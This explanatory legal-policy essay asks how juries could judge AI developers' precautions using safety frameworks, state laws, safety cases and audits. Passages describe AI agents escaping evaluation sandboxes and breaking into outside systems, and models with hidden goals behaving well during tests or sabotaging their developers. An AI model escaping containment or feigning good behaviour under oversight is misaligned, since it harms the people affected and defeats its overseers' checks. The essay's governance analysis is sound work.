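The prosecutor has the better case overall, but clause 4.3 does little to establish it. A developer that considered the right matters could claim to have followed the clause wherever it set the boundary. Evidence about the product would matter more. If the agent had lied to people in earlier tests, or if asking the user to approve each hire would have prevented the death, the jury would have good reason to reject the defence. The draft does help the prosecutor obtain such evidence, because it requires the provider to document its processes.

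OpenAI's monitoring had a similar gap in July 2026, when it did not cover the cybersecurity evaluations. A company could record such an omission as a boundary of its management system and perhaps still claim to follow the standard. The jury would need to know whether the company had a good reason to leave the evaluations out.

### A legal definition of "adequate"

The EU's recent Digital Omnibus comes closer to defining adequate precautions for AI. It bans the supply of AI systems that foreseeably and reproducibly generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of people without their consent, if the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. Under a recital, one of the explanatory passages before the binding articles, adequate safeguards must match the state of the art and must demonstrably prevent the material or "sufficiently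 reduce" the likelihood that the system will produce it.

A provider that installed the best filters available would still fail this test if the filters did not work. For this narrow kind of harm, the law therefore prohibits a provider from supplying a system when the best known precautions are not enough.

Drafters of an AI harm offence could borrow the test, but it would be harder to apply to hacking or biological weapons. A provider can try thousands of prompts on an image generator and count how often the safeguards fail. A developer cannot directly test whether a model would help someone carry out a biological attack, so it has to infer the danger from safer substitutes. The word "sufficiently" also leaves the acceptable failure rate undefined, though for images a court could at least begin with a measured failure rate.

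### Thresholds for dangerous capabilities

Existing standards can help a jury most on questions of organisation, such as whether a developer should have named someone responsible, assessed risks before release, kept records and investigated incidents. The draft EN 18286 also has a section on supply chains, which is relevant to mistakes like the one made by Irregular, the testing contractor. If a developer had no procedure for checking its contractors, a prosecutor could point out that a published standard called for one. The developer would then have to show it had done something equally good.

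Conformity with a standard or framework is weaker evidence for the defence than a missing procedure is for the prosecution, because a developer can have every listed procedure in place and still run a model that it should have kept switched off. A jury needs a threshold to reject that decision on a principled basis. The threshold is a level of capability or risk at which a developer must add precautions or stop.

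In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that their tests could not rule out that new models might help someone create biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues report that all three adopted stronger protections as a precaution, including tighter security and real-time monitoring. A less cautious company might have waited for positive evidence that its model was dangerous. Under a management-system standard, a company could conform with either approach if it wrote down its rule and followed it.

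The draft EN 18286 defines risk control as keeping risks within "specified levels", but the definition does not supply the levels. Its definition of the severity of harm does not require a number. This generality is sensible in a document that has to cover both fall detectors and recruitment software, but it is of little use to a jury deciding whether a frontier developer should have stopped an evaluation when its agents first reached the internet. A court would have to look for specific thresholds in developers' own safety frameworks, which at least 12 companies had by November 2025.

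## Developers' published safety frameworks as the benchmark

Developers' own safety frameworks should supply the thresholds that general standards leave out. In a framework, a developer promises to add certain safeguards or stop if a model proves capable of something dangerous. After an incident, a prosecutor could accuse the developer of breaking those promises, and a breach would be good evidence against it. The developer could try to show that it kept them, but this would be much weaker evidence in its favour because it chose what to promise.

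### How a framework works

A framework usually starts with a few severe harms, such as attacks with biological weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of human control over a model. For each harm, the developer sets a capability threshold, which describes the abilities a model would need before that harm became a serious possibility. One of Meta's examples was a model that could break into a well-defended corporate network from start to finish without human help, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025).

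The developer then tests its models against the thresholds. Testers have to draw out a model's best performance, because a model that fails a poorly designed test may still do the task for an attacker with better tools. If a model crosses a threshold, the developer applies safeguards. Some protect the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, from theft. Others limit what people can do with the model, such as filters, monitoring or restricting access to vetted customers. If the safeguards are not ready, the developer should pause until they are.

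Someone also has to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards are good enough. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, staff wrote separate reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards, which an internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed. The company's leadership made the final decision, including how much residual risk to accept, and could act without the group, but the board could reverse the decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision.

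### State laws that enforce the company's own promises

Three American states have made these voluntary documents a legal requirement for large frontier developers. California was first, with SB 53 in 2025. Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten topics, including thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, incident response and the risks of using its models internally. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

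New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate) covers the same ten topics but requires the developer to describe them "in detail". A large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that these limits were originally $10 million and $30 million. Enforcement starts in January 2027.

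Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Its framework duty and its duty to hire an independent auditor every year both start in January 2028. The maximum penalties match New York's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* confirms that they apply to a developer that does not follow its own framework. All of these penalties are civil, and none of the three laws creates an AI harm offence.

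The laws list topics but set no minimum level of safety for any of them, so the legal standard becomes whatever the company itself promised. Suppose one developer promises to test its most capable model every month and actually tests it every six weeks. Another promises to test "as appropriate" and does so twice a year. The first developer has broken its framework and could face a fine, while a prosecutor would struggle to identify a promise the second broke, even though it takes less care.

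Legislators had practical reasons for this design. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compared nine sets of rules and commitments on frontier AI, found that the most demanding state bills had failed while those that mirrored industry practice had become law. There is also a reasonable argument for starting this way. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence before writing stricter rules. Companies hold much of the expertise, so the law lets them design their own precautions and gives government bodies power to check their claims. The same report treats how detailed a framework must be as an open question.

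A law can gather evidence about precautions without settling which ones are adequate, and legislators in California and New York seem to have understood this. The findings at the start of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), call published frameworks an industry best practice but add that safety will also depend on developers "taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks. The duties in New York's RAISE Act apply in addition to any others, so a developer charged under a separate AI harm offence could not treat compliance with the Act as an automatic defence.

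The frameworks that these laws require may also not cover the harm on trial. They have to address only "catastrophic risk", defined as the risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. Neither the harm to the dialysis patient in the earlier example nor, on the known facts, the July 2026 intrusions would meet that threshold. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not apply to OpenAI's case and that Scott Wiener, the law's main sponsor, considered this a mistake. If an AI harm offence had a lower threshold, a developer could follow its framework fully without ever having considered the harm it was on trial for.

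### What the frameworks promised in 2025

Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the research group SaferAI, assessed all 12 safety frameworks that companies had published after promising them at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Six other companies, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had made the same promise but had not published one. The researchers based 65 criteria on risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on every criterion, weighted the criteria by importance and gave four broad areas equal weight in the total.

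Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Google DeepMind scored 20%, xAI 16% and Cohere, the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best provision any of the 12 had written for each criterion would score 54%.

| Area | Median company | Best company | Every peer's best provision combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides and who checks | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
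| Safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

The lowest scores in the last column are for risk analysis and limits, where a jury most needs help. A company's risk tolerance is the greatest risk it will accept, and it should cover both the severity and the likelihood of harm. No company's framework combined the two. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, but gave no probability, even though a 1% chance of such harm calls for very different precautions from a one-in-a-million chance.

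The frameworks contained few numbers elsewhere too. OpenAI did quantify its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, as a whole generation of improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. But none of the 12 companies set a measurable target for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for people trying to get round them. A prosecutor could therefore check whether OpenAI's research had sped up fivefold, but would have no similar figure for judging whether any company's filters were good enough.

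Many commitments were also worded too loosely to be breached. Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for serious steps like pausing development. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if risks were "material and unjustifiable". Because "may" doesn't require a shutdown, xAI could have kept its system running after an alarming test without breaching this commitment.

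Two gaps matter particularly for an offence concerned with an AI system's own conduct. The median score for measures against loss of control was 6%, and companies mostly described research they hoped to do. Nine of the 12 companies scored zero on looking for kinds of risk they had not yet thought of, and the other three scored at most 10%. A developer that never looked for unfamiliar risks would struggle to convince a jury that nobody could have foreseen one.

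### How the promises changed

A developer's framework is an unstable benchmark because the developer can rewrite it. In February 2025 xAI published a draft framework that set specific capability thresholds and committed the company to having outside experts attack its safeguards. xAI removed both from the final version of August 2025. By then it had released Grok 4, whose hacking ability exceeded the draft's thresholds.

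Google DeepMind also loosened its wording. An earlier version of its framework set a threshold for AI that substantially accelerates AI research, for example to twice the rate of 2020 to 2024. The next version removed the number and used "historical rates" as the comparison. The company also allowed itself to consider how much risk a model would add to what competitors were already creating.

Stelling and colleagues do not assume bad faith. A company may discover that a threshold was badly chosen, or simplify a public document while tightening its internal rules. Outsiders cannot tell which has happened unless the company explains itself. In February 2026, Anthropic explained its reasons at length when it replaced its framework with one that dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. The researchers' 34% score applies to the earlier framework.

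SB 53 now requires developers to explain every material change to their frameworks, but they have 30 days to publish the explanation and the new text. In that time, a company could relax a rule, run a model that the old rule would have stopped and cause harm before anyone outside knows about the change. At a trial, the jury should see both the earlier version and the one in force when the harm occurred. If the company promised a safeguard in March and dropped it in May, it recently considered that safeguard worthwhile and should have to give a good reason for dropping it.

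### How much the scores prove

The researchers scored what companies wrote, which can differ from what those companies did. xAI, for instance, had committed to sharing evaluation results but released Grok 4 without the usual document reporting them. A developer that wrote an impressive framework and ignored it would score better than one with excellent internal controls and a short public document.

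The criteria also tested whether a framework contained a commitment, with little regard to its quality. A threshold set so high that no dangerous model would cross it could still earn credit. Scoring involved judgement and was designed to penalise vague wording. Meta scored one point higher than Google DeepMind, largely because its written commitments were more explicit, although other assessors have rated Google DeepMind well above Meta. The researchers also disclose that SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

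The study is therefore much better evidence of what the frameworks contain than of whether a developer took adequate precautions. Anthropic's score of 34% does not mean that it took a third of the precautions it should have taken, and a court could not use the total to decide anybody's guilt. The finding about the frameworks' contents, however, hardly depends on the weights. A jury reading any of them in 2025 would have found few limits that it could apply to the facts.

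### Breaking a framework and keeping one

A developer's breach of its own framework helps a prosecutor because the company has already conceded much of the argument. Suppose the framework commits the developer to monitoring every cybersecurity evaluation, and its agents break into a hospital's computer systems during an unmonitored one. The developer can hardly claim that the danger was unforeseeable or that monitoring was impossible or too expensive, because it had considered the matter and published its commitment before the harm. In the case against OpenAI, a prosecutor would have to make the same argument from the fact that the company monitored other work.

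A breach of the framework should still not settle the case. The developer may have missed a deadline for updating a document, a lapse that had no bearing on the intrusion. It may have replaced the promised filter with a better one and forgotten to amend the text. Or it may have promised far more than anybody could reasonably expect and fallen slightly short. The jury should ask what the developer did instead, and why. If the developer has no good answer, the breach is strong evidence that its procedures were inadequate.

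Compliance deserves less weight because the developer sets the standard it is judged against, so the value of following a framework depends entirely on what the framework requires. Complying with xAI's sentence about shutting down shows almost nothing. A developer shows a great deal if it names a test result in advance and stops a profitable project on reaching it, because it has kept to a definite rule when breaking it would have been tempting.

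Even then, the jury would have to judge whether the rule was sensible. The objection to a safe harbour for following a general standard is stronger here, because the company wrote the rule itself and the people its model might harm had no say in it.

### The incentive to promise little

If breaking a promise can help to convict a company, its lawyers will advise it to promise less. Current state laws already give lawyers some reason to do this, though probably not much, because a $1 million penalty is only 0.2% of the $500 million in annual revenue above which a frontier developer counts as large. A criminal conviction could do far more damage, so an AI harm offence would give lawyers a stronger reason to change "will" to "may" in a company's safety framework.

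The reverse burden partly corrects the incentive to write vague frameworks. Under the state laws, the attorney general has to show that the company broke its framework, so vague wording protects the company. The procedures defence instead requires the company to prove that its precautions were good enough, and phrases like "may consider" don't help it do that. If courts gave real credit for specific commitments that a company kept, and none for vague ones, a careful developer would have a reason to write clearly.

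A developer could publish a bland framework and keep its detailed rules in internal documents, ready to show a jury if it ever needed them. Prosecutors could obtain the internal rules after an incident, but the public and other developers would lose the chance to criticise them beforehand.

A company can also divide its promises between two public documents. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework while keeping its Responsible Scaling Policy, which Stelling and colleagues considered more comprehensive. Such a developer might argue that the statutory penalties apply only to the narrower document. A court hearing the procedures defence should consider both, because it is assessing what the company knew and did.

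### Measuring against the best peer

Judging each developer against the best of its competitors would also remove the reward for promising little, because a company could no longer lower the standard it is held to by leaving something out of its own framework. If one firm trains an outside team to test its safeguards, a competitor that does not would have to explain why. The gap between 18% and 54% suggests that most companies could improve a lot by copying provisions that already exist.

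Developers' published frameworks work best as a benchmark for governance. Before the study, at least one company had written detailed provisions for a management risk committee, a board committee to oversee risk, or anonymous reporting by staff. None of these requires a scientific breakthrough, and banks and nuclear operators have used similar arrangements for decades. A frontier developer without them should have to justify the omission.

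Comparing developers' published frameworks is a poor way to decide when a developer should stop. A framework that combined every company's best provisions on risk analysis and limits would still score only 39%, and the highest score for loss of control was 30%. No developer had written the threshold that the jury needs, so the comparison cannot supply it.

Using published frameworks as the benchmark also risks comparing a defendant with promises that nobody has tested. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score went to a company outside the five that the researchers counted as leading the field. Some of those companies may have better ideas, but a company can easily promise elaborate controls for dangerous capabilities that its models are unlikely to have soon. A prosecutor who relies on a competitor's framework should therefore have to show that the competitor follows it, at a similar scale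 and with similarly capable models.

Comparing a developer with its rivals should only raise the standard it has to meet. Several developers already measure their duties against their rivals' behaviour. Meta's threshold applied only if a model would "uniquely enable" an attack, so a second model with the same ability might not have crossed it. Anthropic's 2025 framework allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor had reached the same capability without equivalent protection. The companies have a point, since a firm that stops alone may lose business to a less careful one without making anyone safer. But if courts accepted that argument as a defence, each company's lapse would help to excuse the next, and the whole industry could become less careful without any company being at fault.

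A legislature could avoid leaving these comparisons to juries. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) proposes that government agencies identify the best practices in companies' commitments and turn them into minimum standards. California may be moving the same way. The announcement *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) sets out recommendations, not yet law, under which the state would write baseline standards for all AI companies. A developer's framework would then matter mainly where it promised more than the minimum.

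## Safety cases as evidence of reasonable precautions

A safety case is a developer's argument that a particular system is acceptably safe for a particular use, whereas a safety framework covers all the developer's models. *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, recommends safety cases as a way to carry out the plans in these frameworks. They wrote it for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body.

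A company relying on the procedures defence has to make much the same argument to a jury as a safety case makes. A safety case written before the harm could therefore be the company's best document, though the jury would have to remember that its author wanted to run the system.

### Origins and structure

Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan recount in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Offshore operators had to write them after 167 workers died in the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster of 1988, and the armed forces followed in the early 2000s. The regulator sets a goal, such as keeping the risk of an explosion acceptably low, and each operator has to show how its own installation meets it. This suits technology that changes too fast for a standards body to prescribe the right precautions. The company also has to make the case for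 its own precautions, as it does under the procedures defence.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists four parts of a safety case. The objective is what must be true for the system to be safe enough. The arguments are the reasons the system meets the objective, the evidence supports those arguments, and the scope defines where the case holds. Engineers usually write the objective as a top claim, divide it into smaller claims and draw the result as a tree.

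The top claim of a safety case for OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026 might have been that the tests would not harm anyone outside the company. One sub-claim would be that agents could not leave their isolated environment. Another would be that staff would stop any escaped agent before it did harm. Attempts to break out of the environment would provide evidence for the first, and timed drills for the second. The safety case should also list its assumptions, such as that no agent can reach the internet, because one false assumption can defeat the top claim even if every test result is accurate.

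The arguments linking a safety case's evidence to its claims matter as much as the evidence. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published AI framework for presenting evidence that a system posed no risk of a novel cyberattack without arguing why the evidence supported that claim. A model's failure in a hacking test supports the claim only if someone can explain why a model that fails the test could not carry out a real attack. The model may have failed because the testers gave it too little time or poor tools.

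The top claim also depends on what "acceptably safe" means, and the UK has no official definition for frontier AI. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in the UK's approach, including missing definitions of acceptable harm and the absence of safety evidence before release. Until there is a definition, each developer chooses its own top claim, so a jury should check that the claim is demanding enough before it looks at the evidence.

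### Inability, safeguards and trust

A developer can argue that its model cannot cause a given harm, that safeguards would prevent the harm, or that the model would not cause it even if it could.

In an inability argument, the simplest kind, the developer argues that even the model's best performance in tests falls short of what serious harm would require. AISI's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, written with the Centre for the Governance of AI, shows how a developer could make this argument about hacking. When AISI set out its research plans, it considered capability tests enough to address severe risks such as irreversible loss of control, because models at the time lacked the necessary abilities. It expected more capable models to need other arguments.

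In a safeguards argument, the developer accepts that the model could contribute to serious harm and relies on filters, restricted access, monitoring and protection against theft. It has to show that these measures withstand determined attempts to defeat them and are switched on wherever people use the model.

The trust argument concerns the model's own conduct. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) applied it to the danger that a model might sabotage the organisation using it. Based on experience with earlier models and tests before release, Anthropic did not believe that Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, had consistent dangerous goals. A model with hidden goals might behave well during a test, so Anthropic also argued that Opus 4.6 was not capable enough to undermine the tests. The trust argument therefore rested partly on the model's inability, and that support weakens as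 models improve. METR made a related point in October 2026 when it attributed the low risk from Anthropic's models mainly to their limited capabilities.

### A claim about novices and biology

Suppose prosecutors charge a developer after someone with no scientific training uses its model to help make a biological weapon. The developer produces a safety case whose top claim is that the model gives novices no meaningful help with dangerous biology. The safety case's main evidence is the trial that Hong, Kleinman and colleagues report in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026).

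The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five laboratory tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each participant was in.

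Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. The AI group did not do significantly better on any single task either. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any individual AI model.

This is good evidence for the defence. The researchers registered their main measure of success before the work began, so they could not pick a more favourable one afterwards. They also used models without the usual safety filters, which should have made the AI more helpful than the public versions.

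The trial found no significant difference, but that does not show there was none. A prosecutor would point out that only nine people finished. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group's true completion rate could plausibly have been anywhere from a quarter of the internet group's to 2.6 times as high.

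Some of the other results suggest that AI helped. In the AI group, 69% of participants succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the internet group, a gap that narrowly missed the usual cut-off for statistical significance. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In a later analysis that combined the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, though the uncertainty range included no benefit. Whether a 40% improvement is "meaningful" depends on a threshold that the developer should have stated in its safety case.

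The top claim needs several sub-claims, and the trial directly supports only the first of these:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| AI gives novices little practical help in a laboratory | Hong and colleagues found no significant difference on the core tasks | A larger trial that found a clear benefit |
| The participants resembled the people who might attempt an attack | Most had very little experience of biology | An attacker with more skill, time or help |
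| The tasks represented the difficult parts of a real attempt | Experts advised on the study design | Evidence that AI helps most with work the trial left out, such as planning |
| The developer's model is no more helpful than the models in the trial | A comparison of the models' abilities | The release of a more capable model |

### When a newer model arrives

The last sub-claim will usually fail first. The participants used models from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst risk from frontier models. They found that the models often gave wrong answers on one of the core tasks. A later model that makes fewer mistakes removes one reason the AI group did no better. The trial's results would still be accurate, but they would no longer support a claim about the model on sale.

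A finding that a model is dangerous carries over to a newer model better than a finding that it is safe, because a stronger model can usually do whatever a weaker one could and perhaps more. Anthropic has relied on this reasoning. In an Anthropic trial, people had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those using Claude Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63%, and those with only the internet scored 25%. The ratio was about 2.5, below Anthropic's threshold of 2.8 for stronger protections. But a score of 70% would have reached the threshold, and the 63% score had a margin of error of 13 points either way, so the result did not show which side of the threshold the model was on.

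Anthropic adopted the stronger protections anyway, as a precaution. It then required them for any model of similar or greater general capability, without repeating the trial each time. The trial figures Anthropic gave for Opus 4.6 in February 2026 came from Opus 4.

A court should accept the old trial as a reason to keep the protections, but the trial would be poor evidence that they were still strong enough, since Opus 4.6 might give an attacker more help than Opus 4 had. The inability argument became even harder to make later in 2026, when Anthropic treated its newer model Mythos 5 as having capabilities relevant to making known chemical and biological weapons, and thought that without safeguards it could significantly help well-resourced attackers. A safety case for Mythos 5 therefore has to depend on safeguards.

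Developers can reduce this problem by stating in advance which later models an argument covers. Anthropic did so in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025), which assesses the risk of sabotage by its own models. The report bases its argument on Claude Opus 4, lists conditions that a later model would have to meet, and finds that Claude Opus 4.1 meets them. If a developer released a model that did not meet the developer's own conditions, and made no new argument, a prosecutor could show that the developer knew the old argument did not cover that model.

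### Reasoning fixed before the harm

Anthropic's risk reports work much like safety cases. The August 2026 *Risk Report* has eight numbered claims about misalignment, several with sub-claims, and a list of limitations. One claim is that the company has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong.

A dated safety case shows a court what the company believed before anyone was hurt, and a prosecutor can ask who checked each of its claims. Without one, the company's lawyers can assemble the best available justification afterwards, and witnesses may sincerely misremember what they thought. In the OpenAI example, the warning from late May would have contradicted a written assumption in the safety case for the July evaluations. Staff would have had to stop the tests or record why they thought the top claim still held, and a jury could have read their explanation.

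The court would need the version of the safety case that existed at the time. METR (2026) published two reviews of one section of Anthropic's February report, one of the text it originally received and another that anticipated changes to the public version. A court should have a similar record of how the text changed. It might also need passages the public cannot see, because Anthropic redacts text that could help people misuse its models and some commercially sensitive text.

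A safety case can also reveal what a developer overlooked. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic's bioweapon filters did not run for eleven months, until April 2026, on its human feedback platforms, where about 50,000 people had access to its models. A setting meant for internal use had turned off the filters and the logging. When Anthropic searched the conversations afterward, it found no clearly concerning misuse. In its August report, it acknowledged that it had not considered these platforms in February, and it changed its February rating of the risk from "very low" to "low".

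If somebody had used that access to cause harm, the February report would have hurt the defence. The company had argued that its safeguards kept the risk very low, but it had not checked everywhere that people used its models. The company deserves credit for finding and publishing the gap, but the jury would judge the procedures in place when the harm happened.

Many safety cases would not cover harm during development. Feakins and colleagues object that research on AI safety cases concentrates on the decision to release a finished model. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers reduced the danger throughout its design, and that a test flight without a crash is only part of the evidence. A safety case about public release would have contained little about OpenAI's internal evaluations.

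OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published two months after the company disclosed the intrusions, partly answers this objection. OpenAI now believes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and says that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be difficult. Its initial guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and the investigation of incidents. A court could treat them as evidence of good practice from the date they were published.

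### Advocacy and vague confidence

Developers write safety cases for systems on which they have already spent a great deal of money, so even honest ones may look harder for evidence that a system is safe than for evidence that it is not. In the biology example, a developer could cite the laboratory trial and leave out Anthropic's planning trial, which found a much larger benefit from AI. The two trials measured different things, and a fair safety case would have to explain both.

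In an unusual check on its August report, Anthropic gave a copy of Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and had it review the draft section on misalignment. According to The Next Web, the review called part of the text "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also disclosed that senior staff had disagreed about whether to raise the risk rating. Anthropic published these criticisms and called them fair. As the review acknowledged, a model reviewing its own developer's report is hardly independent, but the disagreement it disclosed would give a prosecutor good reason to question the staff involved.

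Another problem is that a jury could not tell from the wording of Anthropic's ratings how much the risk had changed or how much risk the company was prepared to accept. In February, Anthropic rated the sabotage risk from its models as "very low but not negligible". In August, it raised its rating for the wider danger of misalignment from very low to low because recent incidents had made the company less certain, though it wrote that its arguments probably still supported "very low".

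Vague statements of confidence are particularly misleading when a conclusion depends on several claims. Suppose a conclusion requires five independent claims to be true, and each has a 90% chance. Each claim would sound convincing under cross-examination, but the chance that all five are true is only 59%.

Combining safeguards that fail independently reduces the risk. If a filter misses 10% of dangerous requests and monitoring misses 10% of those that remain, only 1% get past both. That calculation fails if one fault can disable both measures, as happened on Anthropic's feedback platforms when a single setting turned off the filters and the logging. The safety case should therefore state which claims depend on each other, even if the developer cannot reliably quantify each one.

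### The Nimrod safety case

The best-known failure of a safety case involved the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had finished a safety case for the fleet the year before. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the loss and published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009.

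The Nimrod safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to passages quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. According to the executive summary of the Haddon-Cave Review, BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The fire hazard that destroyed Nimrod XV230 was in both groups. The people involved assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years, so the work became largely a paperwork exercise. The Review concluded, in a passage reproduced in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risks and prevented the loss.

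Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, added that nobody at the Nimrod's base had helped write its safety case and very few people there knew it existed. Officials had signed it off during a PowerPoint presentation. He also said that military safety cases in general were too long, gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and were written to show that equipment was safe rather than to find out how it might be dangerous.

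A jury could detect several of these faults in an AI safety case without understanding the technology. It could ask which hazards were still unresolved when the company approved the system, and whether the engineers running the system had read the safety case. It should also be wary of the belief that a model is safe because its predecessors were. Anthropic's argument about sabotage drew partly on experience with earlier models, which is legitimate evidence but becomes weaker as new models gain abilities that the earlier ones lacked.

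Haddon-Cave still considered safety cases invaluable and wanted the Ministry of Defence to keep them in a different form. The main reforms he urged were:

- to call them "risk cases", so that authors would concentrate on managing risk instead of assuming safety
- to write them in-house instead of leaving them to industry
- to give the people who operate and maintain the equipment a major part in the work
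- to keep one concise case for each type of aircraft throughout its life, supported by a single register of risks.

The government accepted almost all of the Review's 84 recommendations, according to a 2013 speech by Haddon-Cave, and set up the Military Aviation Authority as an independent regulator. But Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence considered the risk case as a method and rejected it.

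Writing the safety case in-house would help less with AI than with the Nimrod, where it meant moving the work from the manufacturer to the organisation that flew the aircraft. A frontier developer both builds and runs its models, so an in-house author would know the system well but would not be independent of it. The advice to involve operating staff applies better to AI. A shared list of assumptions and open risks might have helped OpenAI connect the warnings that its separate teams saw before the July 2026 intrusions.

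There is little firm evidence that safety cases make industries safer. Sujan and colleagues (2016) cite studies that found a lack of evidence that safety cases are effective as a regulatory tool. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* defends them against one of their critics, arguing that they are neither cheap nor easy to produce and that they make companies take much more responsibility for managing their risks. A jury would have an easier task than a regulator in one respect, because it would know which hazard had caused the harm. It could read what the company had written about that hazard and decide whether the reasoning was sound at the time.

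## Third-party audits and certification as proof

A jury would find a safety case more convincing if someone outside the company had checked it before the harm occurred. Third-party audits are meant to provide such checks, but "audit" can refer to at least four kinds of work, and a company that passes one might fail another.

| Kind of check | What the outsider asks | What a clean result leaves open |
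|---|---|---|
| Compliance with a law | Did the developer do what the statute requires? | Whether the statute requires enough |
| Compliance with the developer's own framework | Did the developer keep its published promises? | Whether it promised enough |
| Testing of the model | What can the model do, and do its safeguards hold? | How staff will run the model and respond to warnings |
| Certification of a management system | Does the company have the policies, roles and reviews in a standard such as ISO/IEC 42001? | Whether managers made the right decision about a particular model |

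Suppose a developer's AI agents break into a hospital's computer systems during an unmonitored evaluation. One auditor had confirmed that the developer's framework covered every topic the law lists. Another had found no breach of the framework, because the developer had never promised to monitor evaluations. Outside testers had measured the model's hacking ability accurately, and a certification body had approved the company's process for deciding what to monitor. The developer could truthfully tell the jury that it had passed four audits, although none of the auditors had considered whether this evaluation needed monitoring.

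### The Illinois audit duty

SB 315 made Illinois the first American state to require third-party audits of AI models, according to DLA Piper (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a move from companies' own reports to independent verification. From January 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an auditor every year to check its compliance with the law's main safety section. That section requires the developer to follow its own framework, so the audit also covers the company's promises. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that a developer can rely on a federal regime instead only if that regime also requires independent audits.

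The bill text published by the Illinois General Assembly before final passage requires the auditor to have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. It prohibits either party from having a financial interest in the other, and the developer cannot make the fee depend on the result. These rules prevent the most obvious conflicts of interest, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, who may hope to be rehired, and the bill does not require the developer to change auditors periodically. It also does not define "financial interest", so lawyers could argue about whether an auditor may also sell the developer advice.

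The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of documents the developer has published. The developer can require the auditor to read them at the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. These restrictions make sense for information that could help a thief or a hostile government, but they could also make it harder for the auditor to explain a finding in court years later.

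The auditor's report must describe:

- whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section
- any material departures, the reasons for them and recommended improvements
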